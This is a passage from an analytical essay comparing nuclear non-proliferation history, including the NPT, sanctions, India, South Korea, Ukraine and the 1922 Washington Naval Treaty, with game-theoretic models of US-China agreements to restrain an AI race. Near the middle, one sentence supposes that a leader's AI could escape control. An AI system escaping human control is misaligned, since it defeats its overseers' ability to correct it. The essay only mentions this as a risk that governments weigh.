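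Kroenig's finding is good evidence against the idea that each American cut produces a little more restraint abroad. It is weaker evidence on deep disarmament, because the United States has never tried it. The American arsenal was small only in the years just after 1945, when hardly any other country could have built a bomb. It has numbered in the thousands since the mid-1950s. Kroenig could therefore compare large arsenals with very large ones, but nobody can observe how states capable of building a bomb would respond to an American arsenal of fifty warheads, or none.

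He also measured disarmament by counting warheads, which could miss the effect altogether if Knopf is right that other governments watch policies and intentions. In the early 2000s, the United States retired thousands of old warheads but also left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and a diplomat from Mexico or Egypt would have noticed the withdrawal more. Only about ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, and with so few cases, a moderate effect could easily go undetected.

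### Did the treaty itself hold anyone back?

Asking why states accepted the restraint of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) makes sense only if membership restrained some of them. According to *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, an analysis published by the Washington think tank CSIS, thirteen statistical studies had examined whether treaty members were less likely to seek nuclear weapons. Only six found that they were, while the other seven had mixed results or found no significant relationship.

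The treaty's effect is hard to measure because of a selection effect: states choose whether to join, and those that join differ from those that don't in ways that would have affected their behaviour even without the treaty. Some members never wanted the bomb and gave up nothing by signing. Others wanted it, signed reluctantly under pressure from allies or in hope of technology, and then found that inspections kept them from building one. In a third group, one government signed and a more ambitious successor regretted it. All three groups look the same in the data, and a government that secretly wants a bomb has good reason to pose as one that doesn't.

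Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to address this problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify in each year, then matched member states with very similar non-members. Non-members had an estimated 6.65 percent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 percent for members. CSIS considers this the most credible statistical answer so far but doesn't call it proof, because Fuhrmann and Lupu couldn't measure everything that makes a government want a bomb. Their checks suggest that unmeasured differences would have to be quite large to reverse the result.

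If the treaty's restraining effect is real, it counts against the idea that members' restraint depended closely on disarmament. Members held back during the treaty's first sixteen years, even as the world's nuclear arsenals grew and the superpowers added thousands of warheads.

Kaplow (2014) argues instead that governments look at a regime's record of violations when they decide whether to comply, and he finds strong support for this in data on breaches of the non-proliferation rules. If so, a state's willingness to go without the bomb would depend heavily on whether it expects its neighbours to do the same. This is also reciprocity, but among the states without nuclear weapons rather than between them and the nuclear powers.

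Argentina and Brazil are a clear example of restraint that did not depend mainly on disarmament. Both had uranium enrichment programmes and had refused to join the NPT because they considered it discriminatory. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's plants and accepted IAEA safeguards on all their nuclear material. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. The nuclear powers were cutting their arsenals in those years, which may have made joining easier to defend at home, but the two rivals had already settled their concerns about each other's programmes.

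### Pressure and superpower collusion

Since the late 1970s, American law has also discouraged countries from seeking nuclear weapons by threatening them with sanctions. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, Miller (2014) argues that governments with a lot to lose took the threat seriously and never started weapons programs. The governments that went ahead were insulated from American pressure, so sanctions had little effect on them. A count of only the sanctions imposed therefore shows mostly failures and leaves out the countries that the threat deterred.

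Miller tested this using data on countries around the world from 1950 to 2000 and a new list of American sanctions episodes. He found that dependence on the United States was associated with a lower chance of starting a programme once the threat of sanctions was credible. According to Brown University's profile of him, *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have done so since. Sanctions can't explain all of that decline, because the treaty was also gaining members in those years and exporters were tightening their controls. Still, Miller's mechanism does not require the United States to disarm.

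The superpowers worked together on nonproliferation from the start, bribing and threatening some of their own clients into signing the NPT. *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (Coe and Vaynman, 2015) uses a game-theoretic model to combine two familiar accounts of the treaty. In the "grand bargain" account, states give up nuclear weapons voluntarily because they prefer a world in which few countries have them. In the "cartel" account, the nuclear powers force everyone else to go without them.

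Coe and Vaynman think each account needs the other. Most states would go without the bomb if their rivals did too. A few wanted one regardless, and if they had succeeded, their neighbours would have reconsidered. The superpowers could coerce these states only because there were few of them. They also had to do it together, since either one would have lost out by disciplining its own allies while the other let its allies arm. Coe and Vaynman test the theory against data on how the superpowers reacted when states refused to join or broke the rules, and find support.

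On this account, the followers did get something valuable from the leaders, which was enforcement against other followers. Because disarmament plays no part in it, this account is the most serious rival to the linkage argument, though its historical claims are open to dispute. *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux 2017) collects reviews by four scholars. The historian Leopoldo Nuti doubts that trouble with newly nuclear allies, France and China, drove the superpowers together. He gives more weight to Soviet fear of West Germany and to the superpowers' ability, by then, to destroy each other. Another reviewer, Julia Macdonald, asks whether a theory built for two superpowers applies to a world in which China would have to share the work.

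Washington didn't enforce the rules evenly either. Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, said of Pakistan's nuclear programme that the United States would "set that aside for the time being", because it wanted Pakistani help after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. Bell (2023) argues that American non-proliferation efforts succeeded because of material power and a domestic consensus that made American commitments credible over many years, and that both are weakening.

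### Did civilian nuclear help buy restraint?

Article IV of the NPT offered states civilian nuclear technology as compensation for forgoing weapons. *Spreading Temptation* (Fuhrmann, 2009) found that countries that received civilian nuclear assistance were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons and more likely to acquire them, even when the help looked harmless, such as training for scientists or a research reactor. India made the plutonium for its 1974 explosion in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. If compensation had led to restraint, countries that received more help should have been less likely to seek weapons.

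The IAEA has also been a major supplier of nuclear assistance, mostly to developing countries, and its assistance raises the same difficulty. States that received its help with the fuel cycle (the processes that turn uranium into reactor fuel and can also produce bomb material) have been more likely to run weapons programmes.

These correlations don't show what caused what. A government that already wants a bomb may ask for reactors and training as cover, in which case the ambition led to the assistance. Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues (2010), in *Correspondence*, contested Fuhrmann's conclusions in the journal that had published them. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, accepts that energy programmes make it technically easier to build a weapon, but argues that two political effects counteract this. Foreign inspectors and suppliers are more likely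 to notice a parallel weapons programme, and a country that relies on imported fuel and equipment has more to lose from sanctions.

Miller's argument helps explain why so many countries with reactors have no bomb. It also suggests that compensation works best when the leader can take it away. The follower keeps the knowledge and equipment from a one-off transfer, but a supplier of fuel can stop deliveries. A leader that offered AI chips in exchange for restraint would face the same choice, because a follower that broke the agreement could keep using chips it had bought, whereas the leader could cut off rented computing power.

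Fuhrmann (2009), in *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements that states signed between 1950 and 2000. He found very little support for the view that norms and non-proliferation determined which states suppliers helped. So we can't learn much from the record about what a well-run system of rewards for restraint could achieve.

### Cases that separate the explanations

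India provides the best direct evidence that restraint depended on disarmament. According to Knopf's summary, Indian elites often cite China's bomb as the reason India needed one, and the treaty that India refused to sign recognized China as a nuclear power. India also rejected the test-ban treaty in 1996, partly because it contained no timetable for disarmament. But India was worried about China's arsenal in particular. By the time India tested five devices in May 1998, the world total had fallen by roughly half from its 1986 level, but American and Russian cuts did nothing about China or Pakistan.

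India later accepted nuclear technology as compensation for limited inspections. In 2008, the countries that export this technology agreed to sell to India although it remained outside the NPT, and India put its civilian reactors under safeguards. These were the part of its nuclear programme that it could most easily open to inspectors. It kept its military plants out of the arrangement and its weapons programme intact.

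South Korea's case shows how much a leading nuclear state can achieve through protection and pressure. South Korea began a secret weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States had withdrawn a division of troops. The United States threatened the whole security relationship. South Korea ratified the NPT in 1975 and soon afterwards cancelled its purchase of a French plant for extracting plutonium. Taiwan also gave way to American demands, in the 1970s and again in 1988. The United States accepted no new limit on its own weapons in return for either country's restraint.

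Protection doesn't always stop an ally from building nuclear weapons, as Britain and France did inside NATO. Hal Brands, another of the reviewers in the Maddux collection, also asks how much of the effect in West Germany and South Korea came from the American guarantee and how much from the American troops stationed there. The answer would matter for an AI agreement, because a guarantee is easier to copy than a troop deployment on the follower's territory.

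A later episode in Korea supports the link between disarmament and other states' restraint. In the autumn of 1991, President George H. W. Bush ordered American tactical nuclear weapons brought home from bases around the world, including those in South Korea. Within months, the two Koreas had agreed to forgo nuclear weapons, enrichment and reprocessing, and the North had signed its long-overdue safeguards agreement. North Korea soon broke its promises, so the gain didn't last. Even so, American restraint on the peninsula produced agreements there that global reductions had not.

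South Africa is the only country to have built nuclear weapons itself and then dismantled them all. It had six finished devices when President F. W. de Klerk decided to end the programme. He later cited the withdrawal of Cuban troops from Angola, the settlement in Namibia and the end of the Cold War as reasons. He also wanted to end South Africa's isolation, and many observers suspect that his government didn't want to leave the weapons to its successors. South Africa joined the NPT on 10 July 1991, three weeks before the United States and the Soviet Union signed their first treaty to cut strategic arsenals. The easing of the Cold War is enough to account for both events. Scheinman (2021) observes that the number of nuclear-armed states had not changed in thirty years, because North Korea acquired nuclear weapons after South Africa gave them up. He includes guarantees, great-power cooperation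 and a widely supported norm among the causes of restraint.

Ukraine inherited about 1,900 strategic warheads when the Soviet Union broke up. Moscow held the launch codes, so Ukraine had no usable deterrent, although its engineers could eventually have changed that. It bargained for money, reactor fuel in exchange for the uranium in the warheads, and above all security. In December 1994 it joined the NPT, and Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders.

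The United States and Russia were accepting binding cuts at the same time, but Ukraine had not made those cuts a condition of giving up its weapons. Russia refused to bring the 1991 strategic arms treaty into force until Ukraine joined the NPT, so the two leaders' cuts depended on Ukraine's commitment. Russia then seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded the rest of the country in 2022. Nye reports that some governments are having second thoughts about non-proliferation because they wonder whether Russia would have attacked a Ukraine that had kept its weapons. Whatever the answer, Ukraine is now a bad precedent for governments considering trading a capability for an assurance.

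### What happened after states had joined

Indirect linkage should appear more in what members later agree to do than in who joins. Knopf records the complaint that nuclear powers keep asking for more, including stricter inspections and limits on enrichment, before delivering their side of the original deal.

The main test is the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement the IAEA introduced in 1997, after inspectors had missed much of Iraq's secret programme. It obliges a state to report far more and gives inspectors access to places the state hasn't declared as nuclear sites. Brazil has refused the protocol, and its 2008 national defence strategy ruled out any extension of NPT restrictions until the nuclear powers made progress on their own disarmament. Egypt has also refused, mainly because Israel remains outside the NPT.

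However, states that are resentful over Article VI don't generally refuse the Additional Protocol. Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, Nigeria and South Africa led the 2016 resolution that started negotiations on the nuclear ban treaty. Few states have complained more about the lack of disarmament, yet all but Brazil have the Protocol in force. Brazil may be sincere in objecting on principle, but it also enriches uranium, guards its centrifuge designs and is developing a nuclear-powered submarine, so it has practical reasons to limit inspections.

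Limits on enrichment have met wider resistance. In 2004, President George W. Bush proposed that exporters refuse enrichment and reprocessing equipment to any country without a working full-scale plant. The timing fits the linkage argument, because his administration had recently withdrawn from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and was studying new types of warhead. But Canada, an ally under American protection with a large uranium industry, also objected, and commercial interest explains its position better than disappointment over Article VI. The United States did better when it had something specific to offer. The United Arab Emirates gave up enrichment and reprocessing in 2009 in an agreement that opened the way to American nuclear trade.

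Iran's 2015 deal followed the same pattern, limiting enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The United States left the deal in 2018. A reviewer for the scholarly forum H-Diplo/ISSF takes this as a sign of how tempting it is for a president to abandon a commitment made by a president of the other party. Compensation is worth less to the follower if it depends on American domestic politics, and the same would be true of a limit the United States accepted on itself.

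The Security Council's votes on sanctions against Iran are evidence against linkage. The Council adopted the first two rounds unanimously, in 2006 and 2007, while relations over disarmament were poor. Indonesia abstained on the third, in 2008. The most divided vote came in June 2010, two months after the signing of New START and a year after President Obama endorsed a world without nuclear weapons. Brazil and Turkey voted against the sanctions to defend a fuel swap they had just negotiated with Tehran, and Lebanon abstained. Four votes prove little by themselves, but Kroenig's broader finding on Security Council voting supports the same conclusion.

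### The strong and weak versions of the claim

Three capable followers joined the NPT without insisting on a binding limit on the leader, which the strong version of the reciprocity claim says followers require. South Korea ratified under pressure from its protector, Ukraine settled for money, fuel and assurances, and Sweden signed although it had failed to get the limits it wanted. All three joined a treaty that contained Article VI, and nobody has tested a version without it, so followers may need at least a promise. But the strong version requires a binding limit, not just a promise, so these cases contradict it.

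Some evidence supports the weaker claim that such limits help. The United States withdrew its nuclear weapons from Korea just before new commitments were made there, and Brazil has explicitly tied stricter inspections to disarmament. The effect looks small compared with those of alliances, sanctions and neighbours' behaviour. The evidence can't rule out a larger effect from deeper cuts, because no nuclear power has made them.

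How far this history applies to AI depends on the follower. Protection or pressure was enough mostly for states that relied on the leader for defence or trade. Japan and the Netherlands now rely on the United States in this way. China isn't an American ally and would be bargaining with a rival whose capability it fears, so it is closer to India in 1968 than to South Korea in 1975. Its need for American chips gives Washington some leverage, but India managed without its suppliers.

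## When does a state that is behind gain from accepting restraint?

South Korea and India made opposite choices about the same treaty, partly because each stood to lose something different by staying out. An invented example, with numbers that aren't estimates of anything real, makes this comparison explicit.

A follower is deciding whether to race a leader to a decisive AI capability. Winning is worth 100 to the follower, and losing is worth −40 because it would then face a dominant leader. Racing reduces its payoff by 5 whether it wins or loses. If the follower wins with probability q, its expected payoff from racing is 100q − 40(1 − q) − 5, or 140q − 45. With a 10 percent chance of winning, that is −31.

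Suppose the leader asks this follower to hold back and offers nothing in return. The follower would then face a dominant leader for certain and end up at −40. It refuses, because racing gives it a poor chance of winning but still averages −31. If the leader accepts a cap on its own development and keeps its word, the follower ends up at zero. If the leader cheats one time in four, the average falls to −10, which is still far better than racing, so the follower accepts. It also accepts if the leader stays unlimited but shares technology worth 15, which raises the follower's result from −40 to −25.

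A follower with only a 2 percent chance of winning would get −42.2 from racing. It holds back for nothing.

| What the leader offers | Result of restraint | Follower accepts if its chance of winning is at most |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −40 | 3.6% |
| Technology worth 15, no cap | −25 | 14.3% |
| A cap, broken one time in four | −10 | 25% |
| A cap, never broken | 0 | 32.1% |

In this example, compensation can replace a limit on the leader, contrary to the strong version of the reciprocity claim, but the leader must offer more as the follower gets stronger. If the follower has a 25 percent chance of winning, the leader would have to share technology worth 30 to match what an unreliable cap achieves. The cap can also work despite considerable distrust. A follower with a 10 percent chance of winning would accept it even if it expected the leader to cheat three times in four.

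The follower's choice also depends on how much it fears the leader. If it would lose only 5 under a dominant leader, racing at 10 percent yields 0.5, while even a cap the leader fully honors yields zero. This follower turns down the cap and takes the technology. That roughly fits the nuclear cases, in which friendly states settled for trade or protection while India demanded limits.

### What the example leaves out

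The largest omission from this calculation is the risk of an accident that harms everyone. Suppose a second racer adds ten percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would lower the follower's payoff by 100. Racing at 10 percent then yields −41, and the follower holds back without being offered anything. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model similar races in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, where each state trades the safety of a military technology against its performance. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance greatly improves the odds of winning. But a follower that doesn't believe in the danger will ignore it, so the leader may have to convince it before bargaining over anything else.

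The example also takes the leader's offer as given, although a leader has to prefer the deal too. It lets the follower decide only once, so the follower can't resume racing if the leader breaks its promise. And it gives the follower only two options, but a frightened government might also consider sabotage or an attack.

### Sharing technology in return for restraint

*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) adds back the leader's choice and the later rounds. It is a preliminary draft that has apparently not appeared in a journal, so its logic deserves more weight than its specific numbers.

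Two states play a game over an unlimited number of periods. Each has a stock of basic AI knowledge, counted in discoveries, and the leader starts ahead by some gap. In every period, each state chooses whether to do research, which lowers its payoff by 1. Research has a fixed probability of producing a discovery and a fixed probability of causing a failure, such as an accident or a tool that criminals can misuse. A failure hurts both states, whichever state caused it.

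Each piece of knowledge yields a benefit in every period, which two states split if they both have it. A leader that shares a discovery therefore gives up half of its value to the follower. Shared knowledge carries no risk of failure, because the leader has already tested it.

Transformative AI is a future breakthrough that permanently changes the strategic situation. Neither state knows how many discoveries it will take, and each new discovery by the more advanced state has the same small chance of being the last one needed. In every period after the breakthrough, the state that got there first receives a benefit and the other suffers a loss.

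Without an agreement, both states may race until one of them wins, or the follower may drop out once it falls too far behind. Stafford and Trager look for a deal that both would prefer. In this deal, the follower stops research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the follower one older discovery, so the gap stays constant. The leader keeps the final breakthrough. If the leader ever fails to share, or the follower ever does research, both return to racing permanently.

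The leader gains certainty that it will reach transformative AI first, while the follower receives a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Both suffer fewer failures because only the leader is experimenting.

A lump sum won't keep the follower out of the race, because the follower can take the money and race anyway. Regular payments can also fail, because they don't stop the gap from growing. Once the gap is wide enough, the follower would give up racing even without payment, so the leader has no reason to keep paying. The follower can foresee this, so it would rather start racing just before that point, while it still has a chance. The leader can foresee that too, so it stops paying earlier still. The same reasoning applies to every earlier payment, back to the first, so there is no deal. Sharing technology avoids this problem because the follower stays close enough to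 race again if the leader cheats.

A payment deal can hold if discoveries are rare, because the payments may last long enough for the follower to accept them. For some of the model's parameter values, a payment deal works where a sharing deal does not. Sharing does better when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is still a long way off.

This is awkward for a leader that would rather rent out computing power or access to a model than hand over something it can't take back. Stafford and Trager mention such access as another possible form of compensation but don't model it. A follower that only rents access keeps falling further behind. Like the follower paid in cash, it would have reason to worry about what happens once the leader no longer needs its cooperation.

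### Neither too close nor too far

Stafford and Trager find that when basic AI brings small benefits, a deal gets easier as the follower falls further behind, because racing becomes hopeless. When the benefits are larger, a follower will do research however far behind it is, because the basic discoveries alone make it worthwhile. The leader then has to decide whether stopping that research is worth what it would have to give up in return.

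As the leader pulls further ahead, the follower becomes more interested in a deal because its chance of winning falls, while the leader becomes less interested because it will probably win anyway. According to the abstract of *The IAEA Solution*, rivals competing for a large prize can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. Stafford and Trager call this the Goldilocks effect.

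In the main illustration, research leads to a discovery in 40 percent of periods, and each discovery has a 10 percent chance of being the breakthrough. The payoff per period is 1 for winning and −4 for losing. A deal is possible only when the leader is exactly two discoveries ahead. If the lead is one discovery, the follower would rather race, and if it is three or more, the leader would rather stop sharing.

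If the harm from losing falls from 4 to 1, no deal is possible. The follower would accept restraint at any gap, but the leader no longer fears losing enough to share anything. Higher stakes can therefore make agreement easier, at least in this model, because they keep the leader willing to share at gaps where the follower is willing to accept restraint. But if both states benefit too much from basic AI, no deal is possible at any gap.

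The leader may also keep to a deal because of the damage it expects from the follower's accidents. If failures are damaging enough, the leader will keep sharing even with a follower that has almost no chance of winning, to stop it from experimenting. A leader has this motive if it worries mainly about foreign laboratories releasing something dangerous, but not if it worries only about being overtaken.

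The model measures these gaps in discoveries, and nobody knows how to convert discoveries into months. So we can't use the model to determine whether China's lag of roughly eight months falls within the workable range.

Stafford and Trager also consider cases where one side can't see what the other is doing. In one, the follower receives the leader's technology but can research in secret, and is caught only if it causes a failure. Some deals collapse, but others survive because the follower would rather not pay for research and risk accidents when the breakthrough is probably far away. In another, the follower can't see the leader's discoveries, so the leader shares on a fixed schedule. This can also work, but a leader that has had bad luck may have nothing new to share, and the follower can't distinguish that from cheating.

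The model places no limit on the leader, which goes on to build transformative AI while the follower accepts that it will lose. If this is realistic, a capable follower could accept compensation alone. But the model assumes that the follower's harm from losing is the same however the leader behaves afterwards, and that the breakthrough itself never causes a disaster. A government that feared conquest, or feared that the leader's AI would escape control, would be agreeing to what it most wanted to prevent by accepting such a deal.

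Stafford and Trager present the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a working example. They argue that the promise of civilian technology was essential to winning over states that could have built weapons, and that the superpowers offered it because several of those states were close to building them. They also cite Rebecca Gibbons, who found that the prospect of nuclear assistance persuaded some states to join once suppliers began to require membership after India's 1974 test. The historian Dane Swango disagrees, arguing that Washington never committed itself to helping states that renounced weapons, and that it shared technology with some states outside the treaty. Evidence that civilian assistance went together with more weapons programmes also weakens Stafford and Trager's reading.

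### Limits on use and promises not to threaten survival

A leading state could also keep its most advanced AI but accept limits on how it is used. In *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024) call this "NPT+", which combines non-proliferation with norms of use. They consider it the only multilateral arrangement for powerful military technologies that has a strong historical precedent. The nuclear powers, for example, kept their arsenals but have not used them in war since 1945.

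They argue against stricter arrangements on the grounds that they can find no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. Great powers have also never accepted inspections as intrusive as those the IAEA carries out in other countries. If that pattern holds, a state that is behind will wait indefinitely if it insists on limiting the leader's development, and might do better to ask for limits on how the technology is used.

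Emery-Xu and his co-authors don't think NPT+ is enough in every situation. AI spreads more easily than nuclear material, and norms of use don't prevent accidents during development. They conclude it is too early to choose between non-proliferation, verified limits on development, and an international monopoly over the most advanced systems. Their historical point concerns what leaders have been willing to offer, so it is a weaker guide to what followers will accept than it looks.

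A follower might not believe a leader's promise about how it will use AI. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, ask how the United States could convince its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Their main worry is preventive war, in which a rival attacks before the United States becomes too strong to resist. They doubt that AI would give any country such dominance, but a rival that fears it might still attack.

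They see two reasons to doubt a promise of restraint from the United States. The promise may not bind the country later, when AI has made it far stronger and the penalties for breaking its word look small. And the people who made the promise may leave office or change their minds. Visible spending on reassurance solves neither problem, because an aggressive leading state would spend the money too. It has even more to gain from keeping its rivals quiet until it is ready.

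Collateral is more promising. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could place a large number of AI chips in a country it does not control and keep using them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could seize or destroy the chips. It is difficult to choose the amount, because a stock of chips that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country with powerful AI. Such a country might also be able to take the chips back by force.

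A rival may not need complete certainty, though. It may doubt that dominance is possible, that the United States would achieve it first, or that the United States would abuse it. Each doubt reduces the reassurance needed to keep the rival from attacking. If the rival also expects to catch up eventually, the promise only has to hold until then.

A believable promise from the leader to limit the harm of its dominance may well make war less likely, but to get restraint the leader has to withhold the promise from states that refuse. In the invented example, suppose the promise halves that harm, from 40 to 20. If the leader makes it to everyone, restraint yields −20, but losing the race also hurts less, so racing with a 10 percent chance of winning yields −13 and the follower still races. If the leader makes it only to states that hold back, restraint yields −20 and racing yields −31, so the follower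 holds back. Washington set this kind of condition with South Korea when it put the whole alliance at stake.

### Should the leader widen its lead first?

McGuire's proposal to widen the American lead before negotiating makes sense in the invented example, up to a point. A wider lead reduces the follower's chance of winning, so the follower settles for less. If its chance falls below 3.6 percent, it asks for nothing. But then the leader doesn't need an agreement to stop the follower from racing, and would want one only for reasons other than its lead, such as fear of accidents or terrorists.

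The Goldilocks effect is a more serious difficulty. McGuire expects Beijing to become more willing to negotiate as it falls behind, and Stafford and Trager's model gives the same result. But in that model, Washington also becomes less willing to keep its side of the bargain as its lead grows. A Chinese government that understood this would discount any offer from the United States if it were two years behind. It might also decide to bargain, or race harder, before the gap widened.

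*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026) provides the best argument on McGuire's side. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models an agreement in which a leader and a follower that starts six months behind both pause capability research. Most of the follower's progress comes from absorbing what the leader has already discovered, which becomes harder as the gap narrows. In Gan's calibration, the follower would therefore need twelve months, not six, to catch a leader that had stopped.

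Under the payoffs Gan assumes, both countries gain from a pause, since each gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly breaks the agreement and succeeds gets 3.2, while one that waits as its rival advances gets 0.6. Without monitoring, each would therefore race, and each will pay for monitoring only up to what it gains from the pause. The longer a country has to respond to cheating, the less monitoring it needs.

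A wider lead gives the leader more time. If the follower had as much computing power as the leader but was six months behind, it could catch up in 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. At Gan's baseline cost, the two countries would never reach an agreement.

But the lead also affects what the follower stands to gain. In Gan's baseline, each country gets an equal share of control if they race. Raising the leader's share to 60 percent makes the follower value cooperation less and cheating more, and the agreement stops being worthwhile after 2.9 months instead of 18.9. So a longer lead helps if it only gives more time to respond, but does harm if it convinces the follower that the agreement will preserve an unequal outcome. Gan says that there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and control, so the direction of these effects is more useful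 than the exact number of months.

Gan's figures also give some reason to doubt that export controls are the best way to build a lead. Halving the growth of the follower's research capacity, a rough stand-in for hardware restrictions, lengthens its catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months. Halving the rate at which it absorbs the leader's methods lengthens it to 14.9 months. ChinaTalk's estimate of how much China gains by following American developers is consistent with this. If Washington wants a longer lead, it may gain more from improving security at American companies than from limiting China's supply of chips, though it could do both.

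In the model in Gan's paper, the chance of catastrophe is 80 percent if both countries race. This figure depends heavily on assumptions and starts from a deliberately alarming scenario. A twelve-month pause by both countries lowers it to 27 percent, and the same pause by the leader alone lowers it to 29 percent. Nearly all the benefit comes from the leader's restraint, provided that the first country to finish can end the danger from the other. A follower that shared these assumptions could reasonably ask why it should pause first.

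### Does arms control need parity?

The rival view is that states agree to limits only when they are roughly equal. Mahmood's explanation of the identical American and Soviet caps is a version of it. An early official statement of the idea is the amendment that Senator Henry Jackson attached to Congress's approval of the first strategic arms agreement in 1972. In it, Congress asked the president to seek a future treaty that would not limit the United States to lower levels of intercontinental forces than the Soviet Union. Jackson was demanding equal terms, which is different from claiming that two sides must already be equal before they can negotiate, though people often confuse the two.

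The Cold War gives some support to the second claim. In January 1964 President Johnson proposed freezing the number of strategic missiles and bombers. The United States then had several times as many long-range missiles as the Soviet Union, and Moscow rejected a freeze that would have kept it behind. Talks on strategic arms began in November 1969, when the Soviet Union had about as many intercontinental missiles as the United States.

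The United States had an even wider lead in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. It proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear activities everywhere, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned first, and tested its own bomb three years later. The American monopoly didn't make Soviet leaders accept controls before disarmament, probably because they thought they could end the monopoly themselves. For McGuire, the important question is therefore whether Beijing would see a two-year lead as permanent.

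He could answer by citing the 1987 treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles. The Soviet Union had deployed a new generation of them, NATO responded by deploying American ones in Europe, and Moscow eventually agreed to destroy 1,846 missiles in exchange for the United States destroying 846. Building up first worked in that case. But the United States was closing a gap in that class of weapon, and it accepted the same limit of zero as the Soviet Union.

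Recent theory also links restraint to equality. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two competing firms and suggest that the results might apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses how fast to advance, while safety knowledge improves at its own steady rate. Disaster becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of safety knowledge. When risk is low, the firms race. When risk is intermediate, both racing and restraint can be stable, depending on what each firm expects of the other. When risk is high, racing by both is no longer stable.

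In the restrained outcome, a firm that is behind always advances at full speed. The leader may stop and wait for it, and both hold back once they are level. This is close to the reverse of non-proliferation, because the leader accepts restraint first.

This result depends on how Fudenberg and Koh model danger. In their model, only the most advanced firm's position creates risk, so a follower can race up to the leader's level without endangering anyone. In Stafford and Trager's model, any state doing research can cause an accident. Their assumption is more plausible for non-proliferation, which makes sense only if a follower's development is dangerous, because a new developer may be careless with something that an established one handles safely. Fudenberg and Koh also leave out payments and shared technology, so they don't show that a follower would refuse a good offer of either.

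In Gan, sides that are nearly equal have trouble keeping an agreement, whereas in Fudenberg and Koh, firms restrain themselves together only once they are equal. Both can be right, because equality makes a limit easier to accept, since neither side is agreeing to stay behind, but gives each side less time to react if the other cheats.

### The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922

We can test these arguments against the first major agreement to limit great-power navies, because Japan, the state that was behind, could have raced. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were all planning new battleships. American plans were large enough to leave Japan far behind, although Congress was losing interest in paying for them. Japan was spending close to a third of its national budget on its navy.

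On 12 November 1921 the American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, opened the Washington conference by offering to scrap thirty American capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), fifteen of them unfinished. He asked Britain to scrap nineteen and Japan seventeen. The treaty that followed allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. It also halted most new construction of capital ships for ten years.

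Japan had wanted 70 percent of the American tonnage and got 60. Its naval experts had calculated that 70 percent would be enough to defend against an American fleet crossing the Pacific. The navy minister, Katō Tomosaburō, who headed the delegation, accepted the lower figure because he believed Japan would do worse in an unlimited race with a much richer country. American codebreakers were reading his instructions, so Hughes knew Tokyo would give way if he held firm.

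Japan did get something in return. The three main naval powers agreed not to build new fortifications or naval bases on many of their Pacific islands, which for the United States included Guam and the Philippines. An American fleet would therefore have had to fight near Japan without a strong base in the area. Japan also kept the *Mutsu*, a new battleship that Hughes had wanted it to scrap. But a separate treaty ended its alliance with Britain.

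The Washington Naval Treaty shows that arms control can begin without parity. Japan, the weaker power, accepted a lower limit than Britain and the United States and stayed in the treaty system until the end of 1936. Parity did matter between the two leading naval powers, because the United States would not accept a lower limit than Britain's.

McGuire's argument is stronger. Katō accepted an unfavourable ratio in large part because he faced the prospect of an American fleet that Japan could not match. But Hughes offered to destroy much of that fleet, in public and on the first day, rather than finishing it and then offering modest limits. In return for its restraint, Japan got binding limits on both leaders and a ban on new bases, which mattered to its security. In an AI agreement on this model, Washington would trade away a future lead that it could credibly build.

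The treaty also fits Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager's point about substitutes. It capped the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies built many cruisers of the largest permitted size. They could give up battleships more easily because they had other ways to compete. A limit on AI training runs might have a similar effect if developers could get the same capabilities by other means.

Japan's resentment of the ratio grew. In 1930 a second treaty, signed in London, extended limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan got equality in submarines and close to 70 percent overall in these classes, but less than it wanted in heavy cruisers. Naval officers and nationalist politicians accused the government of overriding the navy. That November a nationalist shot the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, who died of his wounds the following year.

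In 1934 Japan demanded the same overall naval ceiling as the United States and Britain. They refused, and in December Japan gave notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. It walked out of the last naval conference in January 1936.

Supporters of the parity view can fairly say that an unequal limit gave Japanese opponents a lasting grievance, but Japan had changed since accepting the ratio in 1922. Its army seized Manchuria in 1931, it announced its withdrawal from the League of Nations in 1933, and officers who wanted expansion pushed aside the naval leaders who supported the treaties. Patell and Guest worry that a leader's intentions may shift after it makes a promise, but in this case the follower's intentions shifted. The United States also began building up to its own treaty limits in 1934, after years below them, so the gap that Japan had accepted on paper was about to become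 real.

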